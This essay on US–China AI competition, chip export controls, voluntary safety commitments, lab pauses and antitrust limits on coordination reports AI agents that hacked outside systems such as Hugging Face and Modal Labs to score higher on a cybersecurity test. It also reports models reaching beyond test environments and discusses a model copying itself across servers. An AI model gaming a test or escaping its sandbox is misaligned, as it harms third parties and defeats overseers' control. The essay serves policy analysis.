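The best recent estimate of the gap concerns cybersecurity. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The model was about as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security.

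Five months is hardly shorter than six, so this is weak evidence that the gap has closed. It matters more that anyone can download Zhipu's model, while Anthropic held its own back. The comparison also covers only one skill. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, it also gives a rough estimate of the gap between closed and open models in that skill. American developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer.

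The gap in computing power is much larger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of export controls, estimates that the United States will have six to seven times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a sixfold advantage equals about 15 months of growth. Chinese models trail by much less, which suggests that copying, published methods and more efficient training make up part of the difference. The comparison is rough, because competing developers within each country divide the chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers.

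### American companies that run Chinese models

In April 2026, the two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and they reported on 20 November. They also asked whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

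They found that the Chinese models are widely used, and that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. No American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from two of the companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. It estimates that replacing one of these models, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

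The chairmen of the committees, both Republicans, compare American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models with the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that they recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models instead. An earlier article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), quoted Chinese industry experts who considered the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible, since the committees found that companies use these models partly because they are cheap.

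The committees obtained documents and briefings from only three companies of their own choosing, so their report can't show how common the practice is. But it does reveal a problem for distributed governance. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. The developer of a rented closed model can monitor it for misuse, withdraw a faulty version or refuse to serve a customer, whereas only the company running a downloaded model can do these things. Airbnb does run its models on servers in the United States, which makes it much less likely that customers' data will reach China.

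Cheap open-weight models may also make caution more expensive for American developers, because they give customers one more alternative to switch to.

Chinese developers may become less open. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Such restrictions would slow the spread of new models, but developers couldn't recall the models they had already released.

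### How long one country can slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes slowing AI development in three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Without the last step, Amodei writes, a slowdown "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian regimes, mainly China (also quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese developers would overtake them.

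Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of full speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a six-month lead, the leader can pause completely for six months or work at half speed for twelve before the rival catches up. Either way, it gives up six months of progress, so a gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period.

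Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. A lead of about five months is too short to provide that extra time. This is probably why he also wants stricter export controls, which could lengthen the lead.

The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. Suppose they slowed to three-quarters of full speed when American developers slowed to half. A six-month lead would then last 24 months instead of 12, and the Americans could give up 12 months of progress instead of 6 before losing it. People who think Chinese developers mostly copy therefore have less reason to worry about slowing down. But the benefit would come late if Chinese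 developers still had plenty to learn from models that American companies had already released.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) accepts that the American lead limits a national slowdown but draws a different conclusion. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and that the lead is "nowhere near that long", so the United States probably needs an international deal. Lifland wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, and the United States would try to slow China down.

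This plan uses up the lead at the start, so if the lead is five months and China doesn't slow down, negotiators have about five months to reach a deal before the Americans fall behind. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how much time safety research needs and partly about whether a pause would make China more willing to negotiate.

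David Sacks, a former Trump official, and other influential people in Silicon Valley object that any slowdown lets less careful adversaries catch up. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election ploy. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, which partly meets his challenge. Sacks is right that a country loses some of its lead if it slows down unilaterally, but it can still remain ahead.

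Whether losing part of the lead matters depends on what the lead is for. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He doesn't say which capabilities matter, how large a lead would be dangerous, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Energy, manufacturing and alliances also affect a country's power.

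Rhodium Group traces much of the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A few months' lead could matter enormously if the first country with AI that builds its successors without human help gains a decisive advantage, but losing some of that lead would matter less if the effects are gradual. Rapid self-improvement would also strengthen the case for caution, because the AI would be harder to control.

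### When everyone publishes everything

When capabilities spread to other developers, a slowdown by the leaders is less effective, but Gan finds that complete and immediate spread could remove the reason to race. If three developers published every capability finding immediately, they would all have the same knowledge to work from. None could get ahead, so each would have a one in three chance of winning the prize whatever it did.

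The hazard externality also disappears. Each developer still counts only a third of the hazard it adds, but on a shared frontier its extra research also brings the finish forward by only a third as much. It therefore slows down as much as it would under a common rule.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. First, a developer that publishes its findings six months late has a six-month head start, which by Gan's formula raises its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33 to 44 percent. Second, developers keep some of their research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

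Today's open-weight releases are even further from Gan's ideal. A developer that publishes a model's weights shows what it has built, but not necessarily how to build the next one. Most of these models also trail the frontier, so they do little to stop the leaders from competing with one another. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the analysis leaves out what criminals might do with what developers publish. The result therefore supports sharing research among the leaders more than it supports letting anyone download their models. Even that sharing would need a rule, because a developer that published first would give away its lead and get nothing in return.

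### Controls on chips and computing power

Governments can slow developers outside an agreement without their consent by restricting access to chips, because so few companies make them. Anthropic has pressed for such restrictions, arguing in an essay on two possible outcomes for 2028 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

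Remote access was a large gap in the controls, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could rent one in a data centre in another country. On 15 November 2026, the US government released a rule to close this gap, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its terms. Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The rule took effect on 19 November.

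Rhodium Group estimates the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese firms under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms could rent chips through American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would enforce the limits on renting and smuggling chips and withdraw licences to sell China the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
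|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap between American and Chinese computing power, from 6 times to 12 times. If computing power doubles every six months, that adds six months to the American lead in computing, and probably less to the lead in models. By 2030, China's own chip production matters about as much as American policy. Rhodium Group expects a muddled path between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

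Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia had sales to lose, but his argument matters because, on the estimates for 2030, stricter controls that made Chinese production grow quickly could leave the same gap as looser controls with slow growth.

Controls on chips also do little to stop people, including criminals, from using models they have already downloaded, since running or altering a model takes far less computing power than training one. The controls can still delay developers outside an agreement from training new dangerous models.

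### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei reports that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, in connection with a state visit in September 2026. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and could warn the other country of a danger that its own developers might soon face. It would not limit development, and a government can report only what it knows, which may be little at first, since OpenAI took about two months to understand its own incident in 2026.

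A binding agreement is much further off. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, while China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. Chatham House expects durable cooperation only after a crisis. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think the dismissal reflects current tensions, including China's fear of American containment, and that Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

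*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that slows AI development in both countries. Such a threat works only if China expects relief in return for agreeing. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep export controls in place while seeking coordination. That protects the American lead if talks fail, but gives China less reason to reach an agreement.

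Chinese institutions have also made proposals, mostly about shared standards and information. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese research institutes, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It describes the Chinese government's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that hasn't effectively stopped AI from spreading.

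The conference's next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more practical. One of its three leaders was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. They propose that countries coordinate safety tests, check whether developers keep their commitments, report incidents to one another, and better govern AI agents and open-weight models. For dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test models before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut systems down.

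These proposals overlap with what many American safety researchers want, but they focus on making AI safe to use rather than on limiting how fast developers advance. The report excludes military AI and doesn't represent the Chinese government's position. It found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so countries could often have little to share over a hotline. Both governments might find it easier to begin with shared tests and incident reports, because these don't require either country to hand over its models' weights.

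## What voluntary commitments have achieved

Since 2023, AI companies have made safety promises that no law required at the time. Each company wrote most of its own promises and judges for itself whether it is keeping them, so the promises are a good test of what happens when each company is responsible for its own safety.

### What the companies promised

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do when a model acquired them. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they set.

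METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The other eight companies that signed the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments had none in December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit.

| What a policy may include | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
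|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A process for changing the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

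A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon.

Every company kept the right to change its policy, but not all committed to halting development. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) have policies with all nine elements. Amazon and xAI set conditions for withholding a finished model but not for halting its development. Withholding a model may be enough against criminals, who need access to it, but it wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's 2026 incident, which happened before any release.

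Testing matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because a company whose tests underestimate its model's capabilities can truthfully report that the model is below every threshold.

The thresholds also differ so much that two companies could both keep their commitments while one releases a model that the other would hold back. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, a model would pass if criminals could already get the same help from a rival's model, so Meta's limit would loosen as other companies released more models. The policies also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's includes manipulation and misaligned models, while Cohere's mostly covers risks such as malware and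 discriminatory outputs.

### Keeping promises and loosening them

Few people have systematically checked whether companies keep their promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House starting in 2023. The companies averaged a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

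The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company may have scored zero because it kept its practices secret rather than because it neglected them. Describing security defences in detail helps thieves, but when companies withhold those details, outsiders can't distinguish a company with excellent security from one with hardly any.

Companies have also used their freedom to revise the policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help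 anyone.

Such clauses have a reasonable justification. Once a rival has released a dangerous capability without safeguards, a criminal can use the rival's model, so a company that keeps its own safeguards loses customers and prevents little harm. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

The clauses probably do little to deter a developer from dropping its safeguards. The prospect that others may follow, like the threat to resume racing in a repeated game, deters a developer only if it would be harmed when they did, and a developer that has already dropped its safeguards loses little when competitors drop theirs.

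A good policy also depends on managers acting on it. OpenAI had one of the six most complete policies on METR's list. Yet Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

AI companies' voluntary safety policies became a starting point for legislation, a lasting effect that the companies may not have planned. California's law on frontier AI now requires large developers to write such a policy, publish it and comply with it.

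### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and managing risk, supports safety research, and brings together specialists from member companies to compare methods. It doesn't license models or tell its members what to do.

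In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability might be a new way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a threat might be a group trying to misuse several companies' models.

Companies have good reason to warn one another about attacks, because the same trick often works on several models and the warning gives away almost no competitive advantage. A developer that reports a dangerous new capability gives away more, because competitors learn what it has built and perhaps that it can be built at all. The agreement is therefore likely to work better as a defense against outside attackers than as a way for rivals to monitor one another's progress. Its results are hard to judge from outside, since much of the shared information would be dangerous to publish.

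### When an incident crosses company lines

Mengesha's March 2026 paper is about what happens after prevention fails. The leading companies' policies contain clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each company's policy covers only its own models and treats each kind of danger separately. If a model copied itself from one company's servers to another's, none of the policies would make clear who should do what. Mengesha's other examples include a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories and large numbers of AI agents committing crimes. In such a crisis, the companies, cloud providers and agencies involved might be discussing their plans together for the first time.

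Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and thinks it will persist because everyone benefits when a company prepares for a shared emergency, but the company pays for the preparation. Companies also prefer vague plans, since publishing a trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens the company's bargaining position.

Uncertainty about where the danger lies makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when nobody knew how much was enough, even though the players wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

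An invented example shows why. Suppose each of five companies can spend 1 unit of money on precautions, and each loses 5 units if a disaster happens. If they know that preventing the disaster takes exactly 5 units in total, and each expects the others to pay, each will spend 1 to avoid losing 5, because the precautions would fail without its contribution. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. One company's contribution raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to it, so it doesn't pay. Yet if all five paid, each would avoid an average loss of 2.5 by spending 1. AI companies face this kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows which level of capability would be catastrophic or how much safety work would be enough.

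Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test the plans. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or better access to public contracts and computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions set in their own plans were met.

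Mengesha thinks that openness about plans might help a great deal even without legal commitments. This is most plausible if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would be careful if it expected the others to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that learned when its rivals planned to slow down could use that time to overtake them. Restraint would then depend mostly on the bond, which would have to be large compared with the prize.

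Four months after the paper appeared, the incident at OpenAI gave the companies a real case. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic then searched its own records voluntarily, and a competitor that chose not to search would have broken no promise.

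### The calls for a slower pace

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed at the time that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

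Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so the signatories weren't rebelling against management. They chose to sign, so they don't represent all AI workers. Still, they know the business from the inside, and they asked for a common rule rather than stronger promises from their employers.

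Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of 12 September, warning that AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz reports that within nine hours the heads of three rival developers had agreed with him. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. The exchange also led to a lawsuit, which is relevant to what competition law allows.

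The executives also had political reasons to speak. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The executives may have been sincere, but statements made under this pressure are weak evidence of what they would do after it eased.

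Altman did commit to a specific action, saying that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The sacrifice was limited. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors later that month.

None of the three replies included a speed, a date or a way to check. By the standard Rosenbacke and colleagues set for claims of control, the executives had only expressed an opinion. The replies were still useful because four rivals now knew that the others were at least willing to endorse a slowdown in public. Such expectations matter in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate only if it expects the others to do so.

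### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Five of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop frontier models, while the sixth, Nvidia, mainly supplies the chips.

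Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
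3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The clause on hacking responds to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. The fourth layer might have helped at OpenAI in particular, because executives can't so easily dismiss warnings from safety staff who can report to a board committee. But the committee's members still sit on the board of a company that wants to beat its competitors.

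The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this isn't the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire an auditor, give it a narrow question and truthfully report a good result.

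The accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, safety rules achieve much less without one. In one respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, because companies promise to fix problems but not to stop training in the meantime. At Seoul, they promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep within their limits.

Its supporters disagree about its purpose. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start that the whole industry could accept. Amodei also called it "a start". But David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", and Basu took him to mean that the job was done. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the outcome as the United States deciding to stay with self-regulation.

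If six rivals with very different views of the danger all sign an agreement, it will usually commit them only to what the least worried of them already accepts. All twelve policies on METR's list included some form of oversight before the accord existed. The accord described this oversight more specifically but left out the stopping conditions, on which the policies had differed.

The accord's regular meetings may be its most useful part. Mengesha wants companies to have standing venues where they can align their responses before a crisis, and the meetings could serve as one for the American developers. So far, the developers have agreed to discuss standards, but not emergencies or the speed of development.

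### What the companies actually stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their work in 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's longest pause in frontier training.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Model training, after the Hugging Face breach | Not stated |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
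| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until safeguards improve |
| Anthropic, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days |

OpenAI's July and September pauses followed accidents. The September pause, during which OpenAI signed the White House Accord, came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This system comes much closer to the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues than the September statements do, because OpenAI has used it and has given a response time that someone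 could measure.

A pause after an accident shows less restraint than it seems to. A company whose models are breaking out of their test environments has self-interested reasons to stop, including legal risk and the safety of its systems. Once it has repaired the fault, it returns to full speed.

Anthropic, by contrast, delayed training without an accident prompting it. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

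Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei presents this wait as a small first step toward a limit on AI that improves AI.

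### How much a six-week delay is worth

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

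The two judgements can both be right because they concern different things. Anthropic's research continues while the big training run waits, so the run starts later but can use whatever the researchers have discovered in the meantime. The company may still suffer a commercial loss if its next product arrives six weeks late.

The 14-day wait is shorter but would do more if Anthropic kept it up, because each new model helps with the research that leads to the next one, and the wait interrupts this every time. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the takeoff period would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has so far committed to the wait only as an experiment.

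Neither number measures how well the delay served its main stated purpose, which was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. If six weeks of work made the next model much harder to steal, that could matter more than a few days of postponement. To judge that, outsiders would need to see what Anthropic did with the time.

The delay also looks small compared with the company's acceleration. Ortutay recounts METR's finding, published a few weeks earlier, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, six more weeks at the doubled speed would have given Anthropic as much progress as twelve weeks at last year's pace.

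### The argument over Anthropic's motives

Amodei does not want to stop AI development altogether, partly because he worries about authoritarian states and partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, but notes that at other times it doesn't. His larger objection to the idea of a race to the top is that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, pushes others to build superintelligence sooner as well as to improve their safety practices. The harm outweighs the benefit if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even the best company's practices are far from adequate. He is also slightly skeptical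 of the evidence from recruitment. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rival companies may overestimate how much recruits care about safety.

The comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the pause is genuine. One reader asks whether it is "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another replies that Amodei has spoken so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

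A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If rapid AI development has about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads it but only 60 percent when someone else does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by stopping.

The calculation is valid, but every developer can make it in its own favor. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three have a reason to keep going, and that reason grows stronger the more they distrust one another. This distrust works like enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, except that it comes from concern about safety.

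### The record against the three conditions

Voluntary commitments are worst at meeting the condition that careful developers shouldn't fall behind. Companies have acknowledged this in policies that let them lower their safeguards when a rival does, and staff have said in a statement that no company can slow down alone. When companies did hold back, they mostly did so for days or weeks. They seem to be roughly as cautious as they can be without falling behind.

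However, Anthropic's shares, which it had first sold to the public on 19 November, rose by 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But a single day's price reflects other news too, and investors may have concluded that the delay was too short to matter. A year-long delay would be a better test of how they react.

Outsiders can now tell more easily which companies are careful. In 2022, no company had published a frontier safety policy that anyone could hold it to. By late 2026, companies were disclosing accidents that they might once have kept quiet, and METR could look at Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff. METR's report that Anthropic was speeding up is a good sign for outside scrutiny, because it was unwelcome news for a company that was calling for a slower pace. But most of the promises remain hard to check.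 For example, a reader of Amodei's essay can't find out whether the six-week delay was real without access like METR's.

The commitments also cover few of the actors who could undermine them. The White House Accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer. The Seoul commitments were broader and included Zhipu, the Chinese developer of a leading open-weight model. Zhipu promised to publish a safety policy, but METR's December 2025 list includes none from the company. The other signatories had no way to make it publish one.

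## What competition law lets rival developers agree

The White House Accord commits six rival companies to meet regularly, but competition law limits what they can agree to there. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are hard to defend under American competition law, usually called antitrust law, because they tend to leave customers paying more for less. A joint slowdown in AI would be such an agreement, whatever its motive.

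Concentration sharpens the conflict because three companies can agree on a slowdown and watch one another more easily than ten can, but can also run a cartel more easily. Until December 2024, guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered "safety zones" for joint work that was very unlikely to harm competition. Partners qualified if they together held at most 20 percent of the market or, for joint research, if at least three independent efforts could replace theirs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, doubts that such limits would help frontier developers. Anthropic alone is well over the 20 percent limit by Ramp's count of American business customers. An agreement small enough to qualify would leave out most of the companies whose pace of development matters.

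### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. A developer that slows down on its own doesn't violate Section 1, even if it is responding to a rival's slowdown and hopes that others will notice. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour isn't enough for a lawsuit without facts that point to an agreement.

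This leaves room for the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh model, in which each company stops because it can see that the other has stopped, but much less room for companies that won't slow down without a promise from their rivals.

Once a plaintiff has shown that an agreement exists, courts usually apply one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

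Courts can judge an agreement between competitors by its effects, under the rule of reason, even if it is of a kind they ordinarily treat as automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did this with limits on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. It still struck the limits down.

No single official can assure a company that an agreement is safe from legal challenge, because many parties can enforce competition law. The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the FTC can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

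### From published research to an agreed pause

The table ranks five forms of cooperation by legal risk. The first row follows directly from the need for an agreement, and the rest draw on Felstead's analysis.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing one's own safety research | No agreement, so no violation | A joint decision about what to publish |
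| Sharing incident reports and safety methods | Rule of reason, low risk | Including prices, product plans or release dates |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason, low risk | Access to unreleased models |
| Setting common safety standards | Rule of reason, low to moderate risk | Standards that shut out competitors |
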